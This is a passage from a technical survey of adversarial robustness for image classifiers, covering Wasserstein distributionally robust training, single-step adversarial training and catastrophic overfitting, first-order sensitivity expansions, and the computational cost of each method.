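The last experiment tests a change in the environment, which is closer to the distribution shift that motivates DRO. An agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart in episodes of at most 400 steps. Sinha and colleagues trained one agent normally and another against penalised perturbations of the cart's state, then changed the physics. Both agents balanced the pole for almost the full 400 steps in the original setting. With gravity five times as strong, the ordinary agent lasted 190 steps on average and the robust one 399. With a pole twice as heavy, they lasted 150 and 334 steps respectively. The agents stored their values in a table of 30 by 15 discretised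 states, so the result doesn't bear on neural networks.

### What the robustness costs

Sinha and colleagues claim that, for smooth losses, moderate robustness comes at essentially no computational or statistical cost. The computational claim refers to the convergence rate, which counts network updates. With 15 inner steps, each update takes 16 gradient passes, so training takes 5 to 10 times as long as with ERM.

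The smoothness requirement rules out ReLUs, which most image networks use. Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing them with ELUs or similar units, which is easy but may make the network less robust. Yang and colleagues trained their noisy variant on CIFAR-10 with each type of unit. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar, at 86.0% with ELUs and 85.2% with ReLUs, but under attacks of Euclidean size 1 it fell to 54.7% with ELUs and 64.7% with ReLUs. This is one comparison on one architecture, and gradient attacks can overestimate the robustness of a network that adds random noise to its inputs.

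Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a λ large enough to guarantee strong concavity for a real network brings training close to ERM. By the derivation above, if the loss gradient at an example has size s, then φ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most s²/(4λ − 2L). With L = 10⁶, λ = L and s = 1, the adversary adds at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the loss.

The strength of this argument depends on the true size of L. The figure of 10⁶ is a loose bound on AlexNet's steepest slope. It suggests that nobody can prove a small L for a large network, but it is weaker evidence that the curvature near the data is actually very large, particularly after training that flattens the loss. On MNIST, a λ of 0.37 was enough for 98% of the images.

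We can check the choice of λ in the noisy variant, because L has a computable bound there. Averaging a loss over Gaussian noise smooths it, even if the network uses ReLUs. Yang and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between 0 and B and the noise has standard deviation σ, then L is at most 2B/σ², so any λ above B/σ² is safe. With their usual σ of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, λ would have to exceed 100 to meet this condition even if the loss never rose above 1, but they trained with values of 0.25, 1.5 and 5.

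The safe values of λ would also have made the adversary very weak. A loss between 0 and B, averaged over this noise, has a slope of at most 0.4B/σ. Dividing this slope by 2λ shows that, for any safe λ, an example moves by at most σ/5, which is 0.02 here. The radii reported for CIFAR-10 range from 0.28 to 1.53. So even where theory gives a safe λ, the experiments used a much smaller one, which is consistent with the 2026 objection.

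Sinha and colleagues conceded much of this in 2017. They present WRM as a method for small to moderate robustness, say that it becomes "a heuristic like other methods" when the adversary has a large budget, and leave open how to train certifiably secure systems efficiently against such an adversary. They also note that their convergence theorem covers only small radii and a limited class of costs. They argue that small, imperceptible perturbations are worth guarding against and that a guarantee against them is better than none. The MNIST results support that argument for a small network with smooth units, but they do not show that the guarantee extends to the attack sizes researchers use on harder datasets.

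At those sizes WRM is a heuristic, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it as one on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with ERM and then for another 50 epochs with the penalty method, using λ = 30 and 20 inner steps. For comparison, they ran pointwise PGD training with the same number of steps, the same step-size rule and a Euclidean limit of 0.5. They then attacked the networks within that limit using AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong pointwise attacks.

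| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12% | 0.20% | 87.12% | not reported |
| Penalty method | 90.08% | 48.86% | 80.27% | 1,320 |
| Pointwise PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 80.28% | 659 |

The penalty method was slightly less robust than pointwise training with PGD and took twice as long. The test favoured PGD, which had trained on attacks of exactly this type and size, and a different λ might close the gap in robustness. The difference in time is harder to dismiss because both methods took the same number of steps. However, the step-size rule can retry a step several times and may have done so more often for the penalty method.

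Both kinds of robust training were three points less accurate than ERM on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, whereas the loss on MNIST had been negligible. The gap grew to nearly seven points on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set that differs from the original through natural variation. A Wasserstein ball measured in pixel values evidently does not capture that kind of shift.

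## Single-step adversarial training and why it can collapse

A one-step distributional attack takes two gradient passes per batch, so the natural comparison is with pointwise methods that also take one step. These methods became fast and fairly robust in 2019 and 2020, but partway through training, a network can lose nearly all its robustness within about a hundred batches while still resisting the attack used in training. Researchers have since found ways to prevent this collapse, which require very different amounts of computation. Its causes matter to anyone who replaces a multi-step attack with a single step.

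### How pointwise training became cheap

FGSM training, from 2014, takes two passes per batch. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues saves one of them:

1. Run the batch forward and backward once with the current perturbation added, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the inputs.
2. Update the weights with the first gradient, and move the perturbation by an FGSM step with the second.
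3. Repeat on the same batch m times, then use the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Free training repeats each minibatch m times and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total computation equals that of ERM. Each image is attacked over several steps, although the network changes between them. In 2019, free training with m = 8 reached 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with restarts, against 45.5% for seven-step PGD training. It took 785 minutes, about a seventh of the time for PGD training. More repeats lowered accuracy on unperturbed images, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

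Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a non-zero perturbation, so they gave FGSM a random start. Their attack picks a random point within δ of the image, takes one sign step of 1.25δ, and clips the result back to the limit. This still takes two passes per batch. On CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, FGSM training from the original image ended at 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step attack, while the random-start version reached 46.06%. Wong and colleagues also confirmed that the robustness was real on small MNIST networks, using a formal solver to compute exact robustness at a radius of 0.1. It was 96.8% for random-start FGSM and 96.7% for PGD.

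Their fastest CIFAR-10 run reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. It needed 15 epochs with two gradient passes per batch, while seven-step PGD needed 10 epochs with eight passes and free training needed 80 epochs with one. The totals are 30, 80 and 80 gradient passes through the dataset, which are nearly proportional to the reported times of 6.3, 17.5 and 17.4 minutes. With longer training, PGD was still ahead, at 50.69%.

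On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, random-start FGSM took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both kept about 43% accuracy at δ = 2/255. Later training recipes have improved on these figures.

### What a collapse looks like

Wong and colleagues called the failure "catastrophic overfitting". Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the model every 100 batches. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the ordinary training statistics would miss the collapse.

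A network trained with FGSM can classify FGSM-altered images more accurately than unaltered ones. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. An FGSM-trained network correctly labelled 37% of the unaltered test images, 88% of the images altered by FGSM, and 0.01% of those altered by a 10-step attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that a network can learn to exploit.

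A random start makes collapse less frequent but does not rule it out. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) scheduled 25 random-start runs for 100 epochs each, and every one collapsed before epoch 70. They also measured a shorter, apparently successful run every 10 batches and found that it had briefly collapsed and then recovered, which measurements taken once per epoch had missed.

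### Why the single step stops working

Suppose that the loss bends downwards between the original image and the edge of the permitted region, instead of rising in a straight line as FGSM assumes. Let t be the number of colour levels by which every input value moves along the gradient's sign, and let the loss be

0.5 + 0.2t − 0.03t²

FGSM uses the slope at t = 0, which is 0.2, and jumps to t = 8. The linear estimate of the loss there is 2.1, but the true loss is 0.18, lower than the 0.5 at the original image, because the jump went past the peak of 0.83 at t = 3.3. An attack that moves two levels at a time reaches t = 4, where the slope is negative, and then steps back, so it stays close to the peak.

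Teymourian and colleagues found this kind of curvature in a collapsed network. Its accuracy under FGSM attack was 38% with a step of 3 colour levels, 91% with a step of 5 and 58% with a step of 9. If the loss rose steadily along the attack direction, accuracy would fall steadily as the step grew. They argue that a large, fixed step is part of the cause, because the network can lower its loss where the step lands and leave it high in between.

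Two experiments by Wong and colleagues support this. FGSM started from the original image never changes an input value by a small non-zero amount, so training never covers the interior of the permitted region, whereas a random start with a moderate step does cover it. When the researchers lengthened the step to 2δ, which pushes every value to the limit wherever it started, robust accuracy returned to 0.00%.

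Once the attack overshoots, training makes the problem worse, because the altered images are now easy and nothing in the training loss penalises the peak that the attack skipped. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that a few attacked examples with lower loss than the originals appear before the collapse. For several networks, Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the current weights. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

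Other explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both explanations are compatible with a curved loss. Curvature explains why one step fails, but it does not by itself explain why training reaches weights where the loss is curved in some runs and not in others.

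### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to keep the loss close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed GradAlign, which penalizes differences in direction between the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. This penalty requires differentiating a gradient (double backpropagation), which is slow. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and it took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

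Adding noise to the input achieves much of the same effect with almost no extra computation. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than δ and leaves out the clipping, so it still needs only two passes. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halved the training time and worked better, and noise on the input prevented collapse even without the alignment term. The paper attributes this to a more linear loss around each image.

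The benchmark puts these methods on the same network and training schedule. Its AutoAttack results at δ = 8/255 and its training times are:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 1,902 | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
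| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 2,605 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 19.77% | 28,573 |

LIET removes label information during training. The last row is the right comparison for the single-step methods because it also used weight averaging. Comparing them with plain PGD makes them look much better than they are. The table also understates the risk of collapse, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation robustness from each run. This is why plain FGSM scores 37% here but 0% in the CIFAR-10 tests by Teymourian and colleagues.

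Some methods train mostly with FGSM and add a little PGD. Li and colleagues check robust accuracy on a validation batch every 20 batches. If it has dropped by more than 10 percentage points, they train with a 10-step attack until it recovers. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), Xie, Wang and colleagues run a three-step attack on just one image per batch and penalise the difference between the network's outputs under that attack and under FGSM. Their CIFAR-10 network trained in 30 minutes and had 46% accuracy under a 50-step attack.

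SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step length to the curvature. In the example above, the slope is 0.2 at the start and −0.28 at t = 8. If the loss is quadratic, the peak lies at

8 / (1 − (−0.28)/0.2) = 3.3

Training already computes the first slope for the attack, and the backward pass for the weight update can provide the second with almost no extra computation. SORA uses a variant of this formula with a fixed constant in place of the 8. It averages the slope ratio over recent batches, applies the result to the next batch, and draws the step for each input value at random between zero and the computed length. On CIFAR-10, the computed length was almost always the maximum allowed, so the adaptation had little effect.

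The adaptation mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images. Removing it cut accuracy under a 10-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%. N-FGSM, which does well on CIFAR-10, had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 35.5% for SORA. So a remedy that works on the usual benchmarks can fail on other data, and retuning it for each dataset offsets some of the computation saved by taking a single step.

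Pan keeps a running average of the network's weights, which hardly moves during a collapse, and resets the network to it whenever validation robustness falls more than 8 points below its best. This does not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. He therefore combines the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images and takes three forward runs per batch. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four did with it, although Pan notes that four runs are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Training is also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 10 points triggered it an epoch later, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

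### The gap to multi-step training in 2026

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step training now performs about as well as PGD training under the benchmark's conditions. Pan reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1.05 hours of training, compared with 50.49% after about 2 hours for PGD with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, his method is slightly ahead, at 20.47% against 19.77%.

Methods limited to two passes still do slightly worse than 10-step PGD. With a different training recipe, Teymourian and colleagues measured 43.8% for SORA, 44.0% for N-FGSM and 46.2% for 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Two-step PGD reached only 42.3%, so adding a few steps isn't necessarily a good use of computation. The gap was much larger on PathMNIST, where 10-step PGD kept 50.7%, 15 points more than SORA.

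The evidence is weaker for ImageNet. On a 100-class subset, Teymourian and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack of 18.6% for SORA, 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0% for plain FGSM, but they ran each method only once and give no multi-step result. On the full dataset, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with two-step PGD in 2019 at δ = 4/255. Free training kept 31.8% accuracy under attack after 50 hours of training, and PGD 36.3% after 174. Wong and colleagues later measured 30.2% for random-start FGSM at the same radius, under a somewhat different attack. These results suggest a gap of 5 or 6 points at the time, but they predate most of the remedies, so they can't show how large the gap is in 2026.

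### What should carry over to distributional attacks

None of these experiments on collapse used a distributional adversary, so any conclusion about one is an inference. One concern is that a distributional attack moves some examples much further than δ. The possible error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the distance, so an example that moves three times as far can have nine times the error.

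Whether the attack overshoots also depends on the size of the gradient. The one-step version of the penalty method moves an example by its loss gradient divided by 2λ. If the gradient has size s, the linear estimate of the gain is s²/(2λ), and curvature can reduce this by at most Ls²/(8λ²). The attack therefore raises the loss on every example with a non-zero gradient if λ is above L/4. A pointwise step of Euclidean length δ is guaranteed to raise the loss only if s is above Lδ/2, so the examples most at risk of overshooting are those where the loss is nearly flat, which a distributional attack barely moves.

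This offers some protection in principle, but the values of λ that give a useful adversary are probably far below L/4 for large networks. At those values, the steepest examples move furthest, well beyond the region where their gradients are informative. Results for larger pointwise attacks suggest a real risk of collapse. When Teymourian and colleagues doubled δ from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 43% to 0% for MultiGrad, another single-step method. It fell only to 29% for N-FGSM, so large movements do not make collapse inevitable.

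If a fixed step length contributes to collapse, an attack whose step length varies from image to image may also help, because it should be harder to overfit. But the gradient determines the step length, and training shapes the gradient, so the variation is not random. Adding a random start would be a precaution that takes little extra computation.

Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiment is a weak test, because even plain FGSM training did not collapse there. A more informative experiment would use CIFAR-10 or PathMNIST, where plain FGSM collapses, train long enough for the failure to appear, and test with a strong attack. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under an attack of three small steps rose to 86% while a 10-step attack defeated the network.

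## Replacing the worst-case distribution with one gradient step

Finding the exact worst distribution requires solving a hard maximisation for every training example and finding a λ that depends on the whole dataset. Both problems become easy if δ is so small that the loss is nearly linear over the distances the examples move. The gradient of the loss at each example then gives the best direction to move it, and a short formula divides the movement among the examples. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved that this approximation is correct to first order in δ, with applications from option pricing to neural networks. In 2023, Bai and colleagues used it to build attacks on image classifiers and proposed two ways of training with it.

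### The first-order expansion

For a fixed network, the result is

worst-case loss within δ = ordinary loss + δΥ + a remainder that shrinks faster than δ

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with δ at δ = 0. For order 2 and Euclidean distance, it is the root mean square of the input-gradient norms:

Υ = √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² )

Computing Υ requires one gradient pass per batch and doesn't involve running an attack. Bartl and colleagues suggested using it to measure a network's robustness because it doesn't depend on the architecture or the tester's choice of attack.

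To derive the formula, let sᵢ be the gradient norm of example i and tᵢ the distance the adversary moves it.

1. Treat the loss as linear near each example. The best direction is along the gradient, and moving a distance tᵢ raises the loss by sᵢtᵢ.
2. Choose the distances. The adversary wants the largest average of sᵢtᵢ, and the average of tᵢ² may not exceed δ².
3. Apply Hölder's inequality, which for order 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so the rise is at most Υ times δ.
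4. Find when the two sides are equal. This happens when the distances are proportional to the gradient norms, and the budget then fixes tᵢ = δsᵢ/Υ.

The one-step distributional attack is therefore

x′ = x + δ · ∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y) / Υ

The distance tᵢ is proportional to sᵢ because the transport cost is quadratic. Moving an example slightly further gains sᵢ per unit of distance and adds 2tᵢ to the squared movement. If the ratio sᵢ/(2tᵢ) were higher for one example than for another, the adversary could gain by shifting some movement to it.

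The argument so far assumes a linear loss. For a curved loss, Bartl and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that converge as δ shrinks. For the upper bound, they take any transport plan within the budget and write the rise in loss as the gradient integrated along the straight path from each old point to its new one. Applying Hölder's inequality at every stage of the path shows that the rise is at most δ times the average, over the path, of the root-mean-square gradient norm. As δ goes to zero, the paths shrink to the data points and this average tends to Υ. For the lower bound, they use the one-step attack. The moved points form a distribution inside the ball, so the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on that distribution, which exceeds the original loss by δΥ to first order.

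The lower bound is useful in practice because evaluating the loss at the moved points never overstates the worst case, while the formula with δΥ can be too high or too low.

The proof requires much less smoothness than the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues does. Bartl and colleagues need a continuous gradient that doesn't grow too fast. Bai and colleagues state the expansion for any loss with a bounded slope, which includes ReLU networks as long as no training example lies exactly on a kink. But because the assumptions are weaker, the theorem gives no radius below which the remainder is negligible.

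A smoother loss gives a more useful bound on the remainder. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, proved that the remainder is of order δ² if the second derivatives of the loss are bounded. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, suppose the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L. The linear estimate for an example moved a distance tᵢ is then off by at most Ltᵢ²/2, and the average of tᵢ² is at most δ², so the remainder is at most Lδ²/2. This bound again depends on L, which nobody can bound tightly for a large network.

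### Other orders, and FGSM as a special case

For a general order p, let q = p/(p − 1). The same argument gives

Υ = ( (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^q )^(1/q) and tᵢ = δ (sᵢ/Υ)^(q−1)

As p grows, q falls towards 1 and the exponent q − 1 towards zero, so the examples move by more equal distances. At p = ∞, every example moves by δ, and Υ is the plain average of the gradient norms.

The direction of the step depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change to any one input value, the best direction is the sign of the gradient, and sᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With p = ∞, this gives x′ = x + δ · sign(∇ₓℓ), which is FGSM, the attack Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. FGSM is therefore the first-order solution of a Wasserstein problem. With p = 2 and the same distance measure, the result is a distributional version of FGSM, in which image i moves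 by δsᵢ/Υ along the sign of the gradient instead of by δ.

Order 1 is an exception because the adversary can move a tiny amount of mass very far, to a point where the loss is steeper than at any training example. The formula doesn't account for this, since it sets Υ to the largest gradient norm among the training examples. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, recover the formula at order 1 only in the limit of a growing dataset, where some example eventually lies close to the steepest point.

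### Two images, and a quadratic loss

Take two images with gradient norms 1 and 3, and let δ = 0.1. Then Υ is the square root of (1 + 9)/2, or 2.236. The adversary moves the first image by 0.1 × 1/2.236 = 0.045 and the second by 0.1 × 3/2.236 = 0.134. The table compares this with two other ways of allocating the same budget.

| Division of the movement | Image with norm 1 | Image with norm 3 | Predicted rise in average loss |
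|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (pointwise) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Everything on the steeper image | 0 | 0.141 | 0.212 |
| Proportional to the gradient norm | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.224 |

The distributional attack gains 12% more than the pointwise one. In general, to first order, the ratio of the two gains is the root mean square of the gradient norms divided by their mean, so the advantage comes entirely from variation in the norms across examples.

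In a classifier, gradient norms vary a lot between examples, and not always in a way that helps an attacker. For logistic regression, the gradient norm is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class. An example with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient norm of 0.01 times the norm of the weights, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 0.9 times that norm. The one-step attack therefore moves the second example 90 times as far, although the model already misclassifies it. This is appropriate for raising the average loss but wastes movement if the aim is to cause more mistakes, so for attacks Bai and colleagues switch to a loss that is flat on misclassified images.

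The second example is the loss x² with mean square 1 and δ = 0.5, for which the exact worst-case loss is 2.25. The gradient is 2x, so Υ = 2 and the expansion gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The one-step attack moves x to x + 0.5 × 2x/2 = 1.5x, and the average loss at the moved points is exactly 2.25. The attack produces the true worst-case distribution because the gradient of x² and the optimal shift are both proportional to x. The expansion falls short only because it extrapolates linearly from the starting loss.

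García Trillos and García Trillos work out the next term in the expansion. For order 2 and Euclidean distance it is

(δ²/2) · average of (∇ℓ · H∇ℓ) / Υ²

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. In the example H is 2 and the average of ∇ℓ · H∇ℓ is 8, so the term is 0.125 × 8/4 = 0.25, which is exactly the missing amount.

This term is accurate only if the gradients are large compared with δ. When they are much smaller, curvature dominates, and the adversary should follow the direction in which the loss curves upwards most. If every data point in the quadratic example sits at x = 0, all gradients vanish, so Υ = 0 and the expansion predicts no rise, but the adversary can reach a loss of δ² by moving every point by δ. García Trillos and García Trillos consider an explicit formula for the range between these two regimes intractable. These limitations are a concern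 for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, since the gradients at most examples are then close to zero. Mathematicians are still extending the expansion, for instance in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026), which also treats a version of the distance for data that arrive over time.

### The same step with a fixed penalty

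A fixed λ leads to an even simpler step. Linearise the loss inside the penalised maximum of Sinha and colleagues and keep the quadratic cost. For each example, the adversary maximises

∇ₓℓ · v − λ‖v‖²

over the movement v. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = ∇ₓℓ/(2λ). The loss rises by s²/(2λ), the cost takes back half of that, and the penalised loss is approximately

ℓ(θ; x, y) + ‖∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y)‖² / (4λ)

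This formula does not involve other examples, so the computer can process each example separately, even though the adversary is still distributional.

The fixed-radius step moves an example by δ∇ₓℓ/Υ and the fixed-penalty step by ∇ₓℓ/(2λ), so they are identical when

λ = Υ/(2δ)

For the two images, this λ is 11.2. The duality formula gives the same value. Averaging the linearised gains bounds the rise in loss by λδ² + Υ²/(4λ). This bound is smallest at λ = Υ/(2δ), where it equals δΥ.

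The matching λ generally differs from the λ of the exact problem. In the quadratic example, the matching λ is 2 and the exact λ is 3. One step at λ = 3 moves x only to 1.33x, and reaching 1.5x takes many more steps. One step at λ = 2 reaches 1.5x, although the exact maximum at λ = 2 is 2x. A λ tuned for 15 inner steps should therefore give a weaker adversary in a one-step method, at least where the loss curves upwards.

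The two versions also behave differently as the network changes. The fixed-penalty adversary has an effective radius of Υ/(2λ), so if training halves every gradient, it moves the data half as far. The fixed-radius adversary divides by Υ, so it still moves the data as far as before. Fixing λ therefore avoids computing Υ over the whole dataset, but the strength of the attack then changes during training.

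Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turned the approximation into an upper bound. In the notation used here, the penalised loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ‖∇ₓℓ‖²/(4λ − 2L), provided λ is above L/2. Training with a squared-gradient penalty of that weight therefore minimises an upper bound on the penalised problem. Finlay and Oberman don't compute L, and instead tune the whole weight as a single number. This is convenient, but it leaves unknown which λ the bound refers to and whether that λ is above L/2.

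### What robust training can gain at small δ

Bartl and colleagues' theorem also covers the choice of parameters, where the result is less encouraging than the expansion. If ERM has a single best solution, retraining with the robust objective lowers the worst-case loss by an amount that shrinks faster than δ. This is because changing the parameters by a small amount proportional to δ raises the ordinary loss only in proportion to δ², since that loss was at its minimum, and lowers δΥ only in proportion to δ², since the change in Υ is itself proportional to δ.

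When ERM has many equally good solutions, the theorem picks out the one with the smallest Υ. This case probably applies to large networks, which can usually fit their training data in many ways. A gradient penalty then gives a first-order gain by choosing a solution with smaller input gradients. However, the theorem assumes that the optimal parameters converge as δ shrinks, and it compares true minima, which neural network training generally does not reach.

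Regret measures how much worse the chosen parameters do than the best parameters for the altered distribution. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* credits Fiechtner and Blanchet with showing that the first-order sensitivity of the regret is zero at the ERM solution. The second-order term therefore determines how the regret behaves nearby, and a single gradient step is not designed to capture that term.

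### The two training algorithms of 2023

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues propose two algorithms for a fixed δ. One of them adds δΥ to the ordinary loss as a penalty. For order 2, the gradient of Υ with respect to the parameters is

∇_θ Υ = (1/Υ) · average of ∇_θ ( ‖∇ₓℓ‖² / 2 )

The factor 1/Υ depends on the whole dataset, and the rest is an ordinary average over examples. The algorithm separates them:

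1. At the end of each epoch, compute Υ on the full training set and store it.
2. For each batch in the next epoch, compute the input gradients and differentiate half their squared norms with respect to the parameters.
3. Average over the batch, multiply by δ and divide by the stored Υ.
4. Add the gradient of the ordinary loss and update the network.

(The general formula in the appendix uses the sign of the input gradient. That is correct when distance means the largest change to any input value. For Euclidean distance, the gradient divided by its norm has to take its place.)

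The other algorithm shifts every example in the batch by the one-step attack, again with the Υ stored from the previous epoch, and projects the result back into the Wasserstein ball. It then updates the network on the shifted examples as if they were ordinary training data. If Υ were current, the shifted examples would use exactly the full budget, and the projection would only keep colour values in their permitted range.

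The two algorithms do nearly the same thing at small δ. If the movement v = δ∇ₓℓ/Υ is held fixed, the gradient of the loss at x + v with respect to θ is, to first order, the parameter gradient at x plus its change along v. Averaged over the dataset, that change equals the parameter gradient of δΥ. Training on moved data therefore approximates training with the penalty, but uses a finite step instead of a second derivative. The algorithms differ more at larger δ because the loss at the moved points includes curvature that the penalty ignores, which explains the difference between 2.25 and 2 in the quadratic example.

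### Counting the passes

Training on moved data takes two gradient passes per batch, like FGSM training. Recomputing Υ at the end of an epoch adds one pass for every batch in the dataset.

The penalty is harder to count because it needs a derivative of a derivative. The usual technique is double backpropagation:

1. Run the network forward to compute the loss.
2. Run backward to compute the input gradient, and keep a record of this calculation.
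3. Run backward again, through both earlier steps, to find how the loss and the gradient norm depend on the parameters.

*Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) counts this as one extra backward pass compared with normal training. The last pass goes back through about twice as much computation as usual, so two extra passes is a fairer minimum. The computer must also store the record of the first backward pass. Finlay and Oberman considered this technique, double backpropagation, impractical for large networks, and it also makes GradAlign slow.

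With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, an epoch has 391 batches, and the totals are:

| Training method | Passes per batch | Extra passes for Υ | Passes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 0 | 391 |
| FGSM | 2 | 0 | 782 |
| One step with fixed λ | 2 | 0 | 782 |
| Moved data with fixed δ | 2 | 391 | 1,173 |
| Penalty δΥ | at least 2 | 391 | at least 1,173 |
| PGD with seven steps | 8 | 0 | 3,128 |

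An implementation could avoid the extra passes by adding up the squared gradient norms during the epoch, since both algorithms already compute every example's input gradient. The resulting Υ would combine values from different stages of the epoch, making it on average about half an epoch older than one computed at the end. Even with the extra passes, both algorithms need far less computation than the exact problem, for which the search for λ took about 27,000 passes before a single update in the earlier calculation.

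Finlay and Oberman reduce the cost of a squared-gradient penalty with a finite difference. They compute the input gradient, scale it to length 1, take a small step of length h in that direction, and use

‖∇ₓℓ‖² ≈ ( (loss after the step − loss before it) / h )²

They treat the direction as fixed, so they need only ordinary first derivatives with respect to the parameters. Training their networks on ImageNet took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, 50% longer than training a non-robust network.

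### Why Υ cannot come from one batch at a time

Computing Υ on each batch would be simpler than keeping a stored value, but it would underestimate Υ on average. Υ is a root mean square, and because the square root is concave, the average of the batch values is less than the value over the whole dataset. Batch gradients don't have this problem because their average equals the gradient over the whole dataset, which is why networks can learn from random batches.

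Suppose each of the two images, with gradient norms 1 and 3, forms its own batch. The batch values of Υ are 1 and 3, which average 2, but the true value is 2.236. The parameter gradients are also wrong. In the gradient of the true Υ, the image with norm 1 has a weight of 1/2.236 = 0.45 and the image with norm 3 has a weight of 1.34, while separate batches give both a weight of 1. Minimising the average penalty over single-image batches therefore minimises the average gradient norm, which is the penalty for the pointwise attack.

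Realistic batch sizes reduce the error by an amount that depends on how unevenly the gradients are spread. Suppose a network fits its training set so well that 99% of the examples have a gradient of almost zero and the other 1% have a gradient norm of 1. Then Υ is 0.1. In random batches of 128, the root mean square gradient norm averages about 0.082, which is 18% too low, and more than a quarter of the batches contain none of the examples with a large gradient.

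Storing Υ removes this bias, because the remaining factor is a plain average, but it introduces another error because the stored value is out of date. The root-mean-square distance the examples move is δ times the ratio of the current Υ to the stored one. If the gradients have doubled since the last epoch, the adversary uses twice its permitted radius, unless the projection prevents it. If robust training has shrunk the gradients, the attack is too weak. The projection doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also depends on how far all the other examples in the dataset have moved.

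Neither problem arises when the penalty is a plain average. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that this holds at p = ∞, where the penalty is the mean gradient norm. It also holds for the mean squared norm that a fixed λ produces. The difficulty with batch training therefore comes from combining a finite order with a fixed radius.

In an early example of this, Gao and colleagues set out to add the order-2 penalty to a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other scores them. Their derivation uses the root mean square of the gradient norms over the dataset, but their listed training algorithm averages each example's gradient norm over the batch, which is the p = ∞ penalty. Their network converged faster and had a higher image-quality score on CIFAR-10 than the standard version, but the experiment doesn't show that the order-2 penalty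 was responsible.

### Older gradient penalties and later tests

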